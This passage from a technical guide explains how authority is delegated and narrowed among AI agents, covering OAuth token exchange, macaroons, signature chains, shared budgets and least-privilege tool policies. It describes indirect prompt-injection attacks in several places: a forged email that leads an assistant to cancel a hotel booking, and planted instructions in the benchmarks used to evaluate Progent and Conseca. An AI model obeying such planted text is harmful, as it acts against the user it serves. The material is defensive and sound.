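The first three claims identify the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the time when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the flight agent, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost. The token's scope is narrower than the assistant's, which the standard permits but does not require.

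### Why earlier actors do not count

Under the standard, the booking service must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor in its decision. It must not use the nested entry for the assistant, because the standard describes earlier actors as "informational only".

Suppose the booking service learns that an attacker has taken over Ana's assistant. The flight agent has not been compromised, but it is passing on the attacker's instructions. The flight agent's token shows that the assistant was part of the chain, but a service that follows the standard cannot refuse the booking for that reason. The service could block Ana, or it could block the flight agent, which would also affect other customers. The authorization server is better placed to stop the booking because it receives the assistant's token during the exchange and can refuse to issue a new one. If the attack is discovered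 after the exchange, the server can no longer do this, and withdrawing the assistant's token does not in general cancel the flight agent's, because the exchange does not link the new token to the old ones.

There are still good reasons for the rule. The booking service needs a policy only for pairs, such as Ana and the flight agent, not for every possible chain. The nested entries are also weak evidence, because the standard does not require each actor to sign its own step. Anyone who reads the history has to trust that the authorization server recorded it correctly. The standard also doesn't specify whether an actor that performs two exchanges in a row should appear once or twice.

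The 1993 logic can express which delegations in a chain may have gone unchecked. Let A be Ana, B the assistant and C the flight agent. "C for (B for A)" is the flight agent acting for the assistant in the assistant's capacity as Ana's delegate. "(C for B) for A" is a weaker principal, and Abadi and colleagues explain that C's part in it need not involve any check that B is a delegate for A, "or even that A exists". A list of the three names does not distinguish between these two principals.

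Several engineers have proposed ways to make the history more reliable in Internet-Drafts, which are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors across exchanges. Some disclose every actor to the service and others only a subset, since a company may not want outsiders to know which internal programs handled a request. The June version expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token lack a consistent way to describe actors. That draft dates from April and was due to expire on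 1 November.

### Combining the rights of everyone involved

Once a service knows that the assistant is acting for Ana, it still has to determine what the assistant may do. Thakker's rule for an agent that performs a task for one person is that it can do only what both the agent and the person may do. Ana's grant and her employer's rules add two more conditions:

allowed actions = user ∩ agent ∩ grant ∩ organisation

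The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", so the assistant may perform an action only if that action is in all four sets. Suppose Ana's employer runs the travel and expenses systems, the assistant's maker has limited it to card payments, and the employer lets staff, but not agents, book on outside websites.

| Request | Ana | Assistant | Grant | Employer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a 300-euro flight by card | yes | yes | yes | yes | goes ahead |
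| Pay for the same flight by bank transfer | yes | no | yes | yes | refused |
| Spend 950 euros in total | yes | yes | no | yes | refused |
| Book the flight on an outside website | yes | yes | yes | no | refused |
| Open a colleague's expense claim | no | yes | no | yes | refused |

The last row is the expenses tool's mistake from the previous section, which the combined rule would have caught.

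A token contains only part of the information needed to apply the rule. Its `sub` and `act` claims identify Ana and the assistant, and its scope describes part of the grant. The service still has to look up the spending limit, Ana's own rights, the assistant's rights and the employer's rules.

An agent's permissions can also be deliberately narrower than its user's. Thakker gives the example of an agent that changes a company's servers for an engineer. He would separate the permission to propose a change from the permission to apply it. The agent could then prepare a change, but applying it would require the same review as a change the engineer had written.

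The rule works poorly when an agent has several users. Suppose Ana's department of forty people shares one assistant, which remembers earlier conversations. If the assistant can read only what all forty are allowed to read, it can read little beyond the staff noticeboard. If it uses the rights of whoever is asking, every lookup is correct, but the assistant may answer Ana's question with something it read for her manager the day before. This can happen because the rule applies only to new requests for data, not to what the agent already has in memory.

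It makes sense to run some shared agents without tying them to a user. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets from every customer. Because it belongs to no particular employee, he would let it run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only labels and routing. Those narrow permissions then have to limit the agent, since no user's rights do.

The rule can also be too strict. Abadi and colleagues describe a file server that lets a trusted machine read a program that the user may run but not read. The server relies on the machine to run the program without showing its contents to the user. The machine needs read access, which the user lacks, so a strict intersection of their rights would prevent the user from running the program.

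The rule still works while Ana is asleep, because her rights and her standing grant remain in place. Other agents have no user, so there are no user's rights to check. If the system treats the missing rights as a "no", the agent can do nothing, and if it treats them as a "yes", it skips one of the four checks.

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical company that, in a hurry, lets a purchasing agent run unattended on an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw calls for a bounded mandate and a named sponsor who is responsible for the agent. Auditors can then question the sponsor. But the sponsor's rights should not automatically replace the user's, since a head of purchasing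 may have far more authority than the agent's job requires.

### Proposals for agents and their status

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in layer built on OAuth that many websites use. It would use separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. A service could check each token and trace an agent's action back to the person who delegated it. This is a research framework, and services would have to adopt it before Ana could benefit.

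*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes a smaller change. In ordinary OAuth, Ana authorizes an application, which may run several agents. The draft adds a field, `requested_actor`, to the request that leads to the consent screen, so that she can approve a specific agent. That agent must then prove its identity with an actor token when the application exchanges the resulting code for an access token. A service can also start the process by rejecting a request, in which case Ana consents when the agent first needs access. The draft was an individual submission, last revised in August 2025, and the IETF has listed it as expired since February 2026.

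Workplaces can instead use the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which works through the sign-in service that a company already runs for its staff. NIST listed it among emerging standards in August 2026.

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through her employer's sign-in service.
2. The assistant uses token exchange to trade the proof of that sign-in for a short-lived signed statement, addressed to another application's authorization server. The employer's service checks company policy before it issues the statement.
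3. The assistant presents the statement to the other application's authorization server and receives an access token.

An MCP extension uses this flow to let a company decide centrally which tool servers its employees' assistants may reach. Ana doesn't have to go through a consent screen for each server. This saves her time and lets her employer enforce one policy, but it also removes a chance for her to notice what the assistant is about to gain access to.

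A private customer's agent deals with an online shop without an employer in between, and NIST notes that companies have little or no control over the identity of such agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkeys and other sign-in methods, is looking at agent credentials bound to a user's identity, but NIST said in August that this work was at an early stage.

NIST's project began in February with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. On 27 October, Harold Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in a post on the agency's blog, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct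 from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Under the principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

Biometric Update also reports that NIST intends the tenets to work in combination. For example, preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, and access decisions that are deterministic and separate from the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example implementations. For now, the tenets can guide design, but they are not yet a specification that a product can follow.

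### A valid identity and an unwanted action

Suppose the assistant receives a forged email saying that the conference has moved to another city, and it cancels Ana's hotel. The assistant's token is genuine, the log names both Ana and the assistant, and all four conditions for the cancellation hold, so Ana has lost her room even though the record is complete.

Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, says in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that in this situation the application "sees a valid identity making an authorized request". An employee might recognise that a permitted action falls outside their responsibilities, but Desai argues that nobody can assume the same of an agent. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, raised a similar concern at an industry conference.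 He worries about agents that can prove they hold a valid passkey although nobody has verified their specific intent. Both men have products to sell, but Ana's cancelled hotel suggests that the objection is sound.

Despite the objection, the record is still useful. Ana can use it to find out which agent to stop and which grant the agent used, and she can show it to the hotel. Speakers at the same conference pointed out that a body of law on delegation already exists, under which courts compare the evidence about a transaction with the applicable laws and policies. Legislators and judges developed it with human representatives in mind, such as estate agents. According to the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from the rules on credit cards.

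A verified identity may not even establish which software is acting. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one, while the identifier remained valid. They propose binding an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with what that model should produce. This could expose a swapped model, but the model that cancelled Ana's hotel was the one she had chosen. The hotel could not have learned from a matching fingerprint that she still wanted the room.

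## Narrowing authority as it is passed on

Token exchange allows the scope to narrow at each step but does not require it. Under attenuation, a principal cannot pass on wider authority than its own. To enforce this rule, a system must be able to tell whether one grant is wider than another and prevent agents from removing the limits they receive.

### When one grant is narrower than another

Let R(g) be the set of requests that a grant g allows. A grant h is no wider than g, written h ≤ g, if every request in R(h) is also in R(g). If the flight agent's grant is no wider than the assistant's, and the assistant's is no wider than the one Ana approved, then the flight agent's is no wider than the one Ana approved. Checking a chain of grants therefore only requires comparing each grant with the one directly before it. Some pairs of grants have no order. "Up to 900 euros with one airline" and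 "up to 300 euros with any airline" each allow bookings that the other forbids, so neither is an attenuation of the other.

No service can list every possible request, so in practice it compares the terms of the two grants.

| Assistant's grant | Grant it wants to pass on | How to compare them |
|---|---|---|
| up to 900 euros | up to 400 euros | compare the numbers |
| until 20 November | until 13 November | compare the dates |
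| read and send mail | read mail | check that the list is a subset |
| the travel folder | one document in the folder | follow the folder tree |
| up to 900 euros | up to 950 dollars | depends on the day's exchange rate |
| book something suitable | book something near the venue | no agreed test |

Even ordinary scope labels can be hard for a program to compare. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with the scopes `cart:read` and `inventory:read` that passes on `inventory:read:item:123`. A person can see that the new scope is narrower, but a program that compares whole labels will not find it in the old list. The server needs an extra rule about what the item number means. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls such a set of rules a "semantic ordering" and notes that it differs from one domain to the next.

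The comparison is even harder when a grant contains a small program. In Liu and colleagues' draft, each step in a chain may carry a policy written in Rego or another language for authorization rules. Liu and colleagues warn that checking whether one arbitrary policy is narrower than another may be computationally intractable. Their draft therefore lets a receiving server rely on the issuing server's signature on the record, which amounts to trusting that server's comparison.

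The instruction "Book something suitable" does not define a set of requests. A language model could judge whether one phrase is narrower than another, but small errors may add up along a chain of agents. The assistant might turn "a suitable hotel" into "a hotel convenient for the venue", and the hotel agent might turn that into "the nearest hotel". Each step seems reasonable, but the nearest hotel may cost 400 euros a night.

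One solution is to translate the phrase, before anyone approves it, into limits that a program can compare. Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to "add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent proposes a rule with a 50-dollar limit. The authorization server shows the user a sentence stating this limit and an end time of 23:59, and issues a token only if the user agrees. The language model that interpreted the request does not directly control the decision.

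The translation can be wrong. The same draft elsewhere suggests that "night" might mean midnight to six in the morning, which does not match an authorization that ends at 23:59. Ana would at least see the interpretation before it took effect. If she approved "at most 130 euros a night, within two kilometres of the venue", the assistant could pass on a limit of 110 euros, and any service could confirm that the new limit was narrower.

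### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without asking the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) builds it from HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a key and a message and returns a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or work out the key from the string.

Suppose the card service issues the assistant a macaroon for Ana's 900 euros. It chooses an identifier, `id`, that refers to this grant, and hashes the identifier under a secret key K that never leaves the service. The result, σ₀, is the macaroon's first signature. The assistant receives `id` and σ₀. Before it passes the macaroon to the flight agent, it adds three restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

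```
σ₀ = HMAC(K,  id)
σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, "merchant type = airline")
σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, "amount ≤ 400 EUR")
σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, "date ≤ 20 November")
```

Each signature is the key for the next. The assistant sends the flight agent the identifier, the text of the three restrictions and σ₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the flight agent presents the macaroon with a payment, the card service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with σ₃. It then checks that the payment satisfies all three restrictions.

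The flight agent could try to change the macaroon in several ways:

- To add a restriction, such as the name of one airline, it hashes the new text under σ₃. It has σ₃, so this works.
- To remove the date, it would have to present σ₂. But σ₂ was the key that produced σ₃, and the flight agent cannot recover a key from its output.
- To remove the limit of 400 euros and keep the date, it would have to hash the date under σ₁, which it never received.
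- To change 400 to 800, it would also need σ₁.
- It can add a new line with the text "amount ≤ 800 EUR", but this has no effect because the payment must still satisfy the line with 400.

The last case shows why macaroons largely avoid the problem of comparing grants. Every restriction must hold, so adding one either shrinks the set of allowed requests or leaves it unchanged. The card service never has to determine which of two restrictions is narrower. Similarly, Madden (2024), in a talk on using macaroons with OAuth, explains that a token with several expiry times expires at the earliest one.

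The card service must check each payment against every restriction, and it refuses the payment unless it can confirm that all of them are met. If the assistant added "the flight must be suitable", the card service would have no way to check this, so it would refuse every payment made with the macaroon, even for a suitable flight.

The restrictions bind only those who receive the narrower version. The assistant still has σ₀, so it can spend up to 900 euros. A macaroon also works for anyone who copies it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular device or network address.

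Some conditions depend on facts that the card service does not have, such as whether Ana's department still approves the trip. For these, Birgisson and colleagues designed third-party caveats, which require proof from another service. The assistant generates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the department's server and one for the card service. The flight agent takes the caveat to the department's server, which checks that the trip is still approved and returns the proof, a second macaroon signed under the new key. The card service decrypts its own copy of the key and verifies the proof. The proof can expire within minutes, and the card service needs no direct relationship with Ana's department.

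### Chains that others can verify

The airline cannot check the flight agent's macaroon by itself, because verification requires K. The card service therefore has to either verify every macaroon it issues or share K, which would let anyone who has it create macaroons with no restrictions.

Chains of digital signatures remove this limitation. A signer creates a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. SPKI, a certificate system from the 1990s, used such signatures to let one key holder authorize another key. For Ana's trip, a chain could work as follows.

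1. The card service signs a statement that the assistant's public key may spend up to 900 euros.
2. The assistant signs a statement that the flight agent's public key may spend up to 400 euros with airlines.
3. The flight agent signs its payment request and attaches both statements.
4. The airline checks all three signatures, beginning with the card service's public key, and checks that the request satisfies both statements.

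The flight agent cannot drop the second statement, because the first one authorizes the assistant's key and the flight agent does not have the assistant's private key. It can add a third statement to narrow the authority further for another agent.

Biscuit is a more recent token format that also uses public keys and lets a holder narrow a token's authority without contacting the issuer. Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, points out that Biscuit writes its restrictions in Datalog, a logic language, and uses a data format outside the IETF's standards. A service that already handles OAuth tokens would need new software to read Biscuit tokens.

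Public-key cryptography also takes more computing time. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and one RSA signature took 458. Their public-key version of macaroons requires a new RSA key pair at each handover, which took 54,000 microseconds to create, or about a twentieth of a second. That delay hardly matters to an agent that books one flight, but it could matter to a service that handles millions of requests. The measurements date from 2014 and used an older kind of key, so the gap may be smaller today. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over systems like SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

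### Kinds of delegation in a graph

A service can also keep the limits in a central record and give agents tokens that merely identify them. Ibrahim and Li take this approach. They distinguish several kinds of delegation, which a system can combine:

| Kind | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | everything the delegator can do | the assistant can do whatever Ana can |
| Scoped | some actions or resources | the flight agent can read only the travel folder |
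| Conditional | use while a condition holds | the assistant can read mail only on the company network |
| Depth-bounded | up to K further handovers | with K = 1, the assistant can start the flight agent, which cannot start another |
| Temporal | use during a set period | the grant ends on 20 November |

They also include group delegation, which takes effect only if several people authorize it.

Their system stores these relationships as a graph and answers each request by searching it. In simplified notation, the entries for a folder of Ana's travel documents might be:

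```
ana            can view       travel-folder
ana            delegates to   assistant      (until 20 November)
assistant      delegates to   flight-agent
travel-folder  belongs to     trip
session-1      runs           flight-agent
session-1      is active in   trip
```

When the flight agent asks to view the folder, the system builds two sets. The first contains every agent reachable through valid delegations from someone with permission to view the folder. The system finds Ana, follows her delegation to the assistant and then reaches the flight agent. The second contains every agent with an active session in the folder's area, here called "trip". The flight agent is in both sets, so it can view the folder. The system searches the current graph each time, so the flight agent loses access if Ana's delegation expires, if its own session ends or if Ana loses access.

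Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can obtain a permission only if there is a person who has that permission, a valid chain of delegations and a suitable session. In tests on synthetic data with up to 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest cases, checks took about twice as long on average as in the same system without agents.

The proof leaves two gaps. First, one delegation link in the basic model covers every permission, so if Ana could edit the folder, the flight agent could too, unless a condition on the link prevented it. Second, the active session limits where the agent can work, but the policy designer still has to supply a general test for whether each handover narrows authority.

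The proof also requires only that some suitable person exists, not that the agent is working for that person at the time. Suppose Ana and her manager both delegate to the department's shared assistant, which has a session in an area containing the manager's private folder. The check would let the assistant open that folder while working for Ana. Giving each person's assistant a separate identity in the graph would prevent this.

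### How OAuth tokens carry limits

An ordinary OAuth scope has no place for an amount. Rich Authorization Requests, published as RFC 9396, let an application describe what it wants in a structured object instead. Adapted from an example by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, the request for Ana's card could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
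  "instructedAmount": {
    "notMoreThan": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "900.00" }
  }
}
```

A program can easily compare 400.00 with 900.00 in such an object. Whoever defines the "payment" type still has to specify how to compare its other fields, and whether the amount applies to each payment or to their total.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) covers a later stage, when a request has reached a company and passes through several of its internal services. The company's public endpoint receives the flight agent's access token and sends it, with details of the request, to an internal token service. The token service returns a signed token for this one transaction that lasts minutes or less. Each internal service passes the same token to the next.

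The token fixes the details of the request so that no service along the way can change them unnoticed. If the request is for a seat at 280 euros, a compromised internal service cannot change the price to 800 without breaking the signature. But the token works only within one organisation's trust domain, so it cannot carry Ana's limit from her assistant to an unrelated airline. It may remain valid after the original access token has expired, if the company's policy allows. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes extra fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it.

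Several drafts from 2026 would make narrowing compulsory along a whole chain of agents. They differ mainly in who creates the narrower token. In both drafts by Liu and his co-authors, the authorization server creates it at every handover. The server can refuse a request or ask the user for approval, and it has information about every agent involved. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* adds a signed record for each handover, whereas the existing `act` claim only identifies the actors. Each record takes 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the suggested maximum of five handovers could add 5 kilobytes to a token, and many web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers.

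Li and colleagues let the holder create the narrower token. The authorization server issues the assistant a delegation token tied to a signing key, which the assistant uses to sign narrower tokens for other agents. The server receives no record of these tokens, which protects Ana's privacy but leaves it without a log of who received what. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) also lets holders narrow tokens offline, with limits on which tools an agent may use and which values it may pass to them. Asor's September version combines Rich Authorization Requests with an offline check that scope, depth and expiry never increase.

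*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) requires the service to check every link in the chain. Suppose Ana's grant is for 900 euros, the assistant passes on 400 to the flight agent, and the flight agent then claims to pass on 600 to a helper. A service that compared only the first and last amounts would accept the helper's 600 because it is less than Ana's 900. Checking each link shows that the flight agent ���passed on more than the 400 it received.

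Most of this work is still at an early stage:

| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | published standard |
| *Transaction Tokens* | working-group draft with consensus, due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| *Transaction Tokens For Agents* | individual draft, expiry date 23 November 2026 |
| *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* | individual draft, expiry date 8 December 2026 |
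| *Attenuating Authorization Tokens* | individual draft, expiry date 17 December 2026 |
| *Agent Delegation Chain* | individual draft, revised September 2026 |
| *An Attenuated Delegation Profile* | individual draft, expiry date 4 March 2027 |
| *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* | individual draft, March version expired 3 September 2026 |
| *Agent Operation Authorization* | individual draft, March version expired 17 September 2026 |

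### Two valid tokens and one budget

If the assistant gives the flight and hotel agents each a token for the full 900 euros, they can spend 1,800 euros between them. Attenuation does not prevent this, because each limit is no higher than the assistant's own. Every signature is valid, and both chains lead back to Ana. Keeping a separate running total for each token would not help either. If the assistant also spends from its own token, the total could reach 2,700 euros.

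*Agent Operation Authorization* requires each agent to receive strictly less authority than the agent before it, but this does not solve the problem, because two tokens for 899 euros each would meet the requirement and together allow 1,798 euros. Limiting the length of the chain doesn't help either, because both agents are only one handover away from the assistant.

Attenuation guarantees that the flight agent and the hotel agent each spend at most 900, but Ana wants their combined spending to be at most 900. The flight agent's chain does not include the hotel agent's token, so a service that reads only one chain cannot check the total. The graph of relationships contains both agents but does not record what they have spent.

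A single token can cause the same problem if the service checks each payment separately. The sample rule in *Agent Operation Authorization* allows any transaction of up to 50 dollars, so an agent could make twenty such payments. Whether the next payment is acceptable depends on earlier payments, but a signed token does not change to record them.

Ana's assistant could split the budget in advance, giving 400 euros to the flight agent and 500 to the hotel agent and keeping nothing for itself. If the service that accepts each token tracks how much has been spent with that token, the total cannot exceed 900 euros. The two agents don't need to communicate, and they can use separate payment services. But someone has to check that the shares total no more than 900 euros. If the assistant creates the tokens offline, it could give each agent the full 900, and a service could not detect this from one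 token alone. The card service could issue both shares itself and cancel the original token, but this would require another request to the issuer.

Splitting can also block trips that Ana can afford. If the flight costs 430 euros and the hotel 420, the total is 850, but the flight agent cannot pay because the fare exceeds its share. The hotel agent has 80 euros to spare but cannot safely hand them over, because even if it created a narrower token for 420, it would still have the old one for 500. Moving money safely between the shares requires the card service to cancel the old tokens and issue new ones.

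To estimate how many affordable trips a split budget would block, suppose every pair of flight and hotel prices that adds up to at most 900 euros is equally likely. On a chart with one price on each axis, these pairs form a triangle with an area of 900 × 900 / 2 = 405,000. A split that gives *a* euros to the flight allows only the pairs in a rectangle with an area of *a* × (900 − *a*). The largest such rectangle, at 450 euros each, has an area of 202,500, so even the best split would block half of the affordable trips. With three agents and equal shares, seven out of nine would be blocked. Real prices are not spread so evenly, and a good estimate of the airfare would reduce the share of trips blocked.

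The alternative is a shared counter. Both tokens refer to the same budget, and the card service keeps one total for it:

1. The flight agent asks to pay 430 euros.
2. The card service adds this to everything already spent or on hold for the trip.
3. If the sum is at most 900, it places a hold on the 430 euros. Otherwise it refuses.
4. When the payment goes through, the hold becomes spending. If the payment definitely fails, the service releases the hold.

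The service has to perform the second and third steps as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests for 500 euros arrive together, the service could check both against the unused budget and allow both.

A shared counter allows any combination of prices within the budget, but the agents need to reach it for every payment, so neither can book if it is offline. Whoever runs it can also see all the spending on the trip. The agent that pays first can leave too little for the other. With a budget of 900 euros, an 850-euro flight would leave 50 euros for the hotel. Adding a limit for each agent reduces this risk. If each can spend at most 600 euros, the hotel agent will always have at least 300.

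For Ana's trip, the counter is the better choice as long as both agents pay with her card, since the card service already handles every payment. The counter is harder to arrange if the hotel agent pays from her employer's travel account, because neither payment service could then track the total by itself, and both would have to check with a separate budget service. A third-party caveat in each token could require the budget service's approval. Each proof of approval would have to specify one amount and one payment, and the payment service would have to accept it only once, so that an agent couldn't reuse it for a second booking.

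## Fitting permissions to a task that is not fully known in advance

A spending limit still leaves Ana's assistant a choice of how to arrange the trip. To choose among twelve hotels near the venue, it can compare their web pages itself, or it can send Ana's itinerary to an outside comparison service, which learns when she will be away from home.

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should therefore begin with the choice of plan. Let Π be the set of plans that would achieve the goal well enough, A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for

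π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If no plan fits, the agent can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a more modest result or ask the user to clarify. If several fit, it should also consider how much access and disclosure each one involves. Some plans have no obvious order. The local comparison might require the assistant to read more of Ana's mail, while the outside service would see less of it but belongs to another company.

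Setting G in the first place is harder. A grant wide enough for every plan can be misused, and a narrow one may stop the assistant before it finishes the task. Several research systems are designed to derive suitable permissions from the task.

### Rules on tool calls

An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of agent frameworks, reports that the frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent gets but do not by default check whether each call is authorised. Without that check, an assistant with a mail tool could write to anyone.

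Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, add such a check. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. In simplified notation, part of Ana's might be:

```
allow   search_mail   when sender = "info@conference.example"
allow   send_mail     when to = "desk@hotel.example"
forbid  send_mail     when attachment = "passport.pdf"
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default the agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can try something else.

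A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can revise the policy after each tool call:

1. The model sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, and judges whether the policy may need an update.
2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not.
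4. If there is no such call, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval.

The solver compares grants as described in the previous section, which is feasible here because Progent's rules use only a limited range of conditions, such as number comparisons and text patterns. Once the assistant has found the hotel's address, Progent can restrict the assistant's mail to that address without asking anyone. A new right to make payments would need approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals.

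Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Some of the material the agents read contains planted instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of successful attacks was:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
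| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

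The 1.0% figure is a weak test of Progent's guarantee against unapproved expansion. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in that setting to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee could not block anything. The result mainly shows that the model wrote good policies. The guarantee matters more when someone reviews the expansions, which made up only 6% of policy updates. The updates also add overhead, since each tool call can lead to two more calls to a language model.

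*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written policies are prone to error and that planted text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax a restriction. The solver turns such a relaxation into a request for approval, so Ana's protection depends on how carefully she reads the request. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules. For example, a hotel could word its listing so that the assistant prefers it to better hotels, and the booking would pass every check.

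### A policy written before the agent reads anything untrusted

One way to keep planted text from influencing a policy is to finish the policy before the agent reads any such text. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca that does this. Its policy writer, also a language model, receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, file names and email users' addresses, but not the contents of files or messages.

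The model writes a policy that specifies, for each operation, whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy allows the agent to send mail from Alice to work addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and it forbids deletion. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy. A planted instruction can still mislead the agent, but it can't change what the policy allows the agent to do.

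Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 tasks with files and email, such as backing up important documents, and ran each task five times. They also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
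| Fixed: nothing that changes data | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca reduced the number of completed tasks by two on average, about the same as the permissive fixed policy, which did not block the forwarding. Some tasks failed because Conseca blocked harmless steps that they did not strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it. Generating a policy can also take several seconds per task. The authors wrote the tasks themselves and call the results preliminary. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

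The method's main weakness is that the policy writer, by design, does not receive the emails the agent reads. If Ana tells the assistant to do whatever her manager asks in an email, the policy writer cannot determine which actions to allow. In the experiment, Conseca allowed the forwarding when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Giving the policy writer more trusted context would make the policies more precise but would also give attackers more places to hide instructions, since even a long email address could contain them.

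The rules can also be too loose. The sample policy for Alice searches for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would accept an address at "work.com.example", which could belong to anyone. And because Conseca checks each action separately, a policy that allows one email to a colleague also allows a thousand.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same order of events to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, uses a prediction of what the task will need to set a ceiling on authority before any repository text or tool output is available. Agents that the first agent starts can receive only authority within this ceiling. Ana's ceiling would have to be set on the first day and allow for both the flight agent and the hotel agent.

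### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a least-privilege framework that starts from the agent's proposed plan. The framework arranges permissions in a hierarchy, in which broad scopes include narrower ones, and looks for the least permissive set that covers every call in the plan.

In general form, this is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Give each scope s a cost w(s), which is higher for more sensitive access, and let x(s) be 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not. The problem is then to

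minimise Σ w(s) · x(s)

so that, for every call in the plan, at least one chosen scope allows it. Suppose the assistant plans to read a message and add an event to Ana's calendar. If reading mail costs 3, adding events costs 2 and full control of the calendar costs 6, the best choice is the first two scopes, at a total cost of 5.

The smallest set may not be unique. Suppose Ana's provider lets a program open a hotel confirmation with either of two scopes. One allows it to read all her mail, and the other allows it to read and delete mail in her travel folder. The first covers more messages but fewer operations, so neither is narrower. The choice then depends on the weights w(s), which someone has to set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique.

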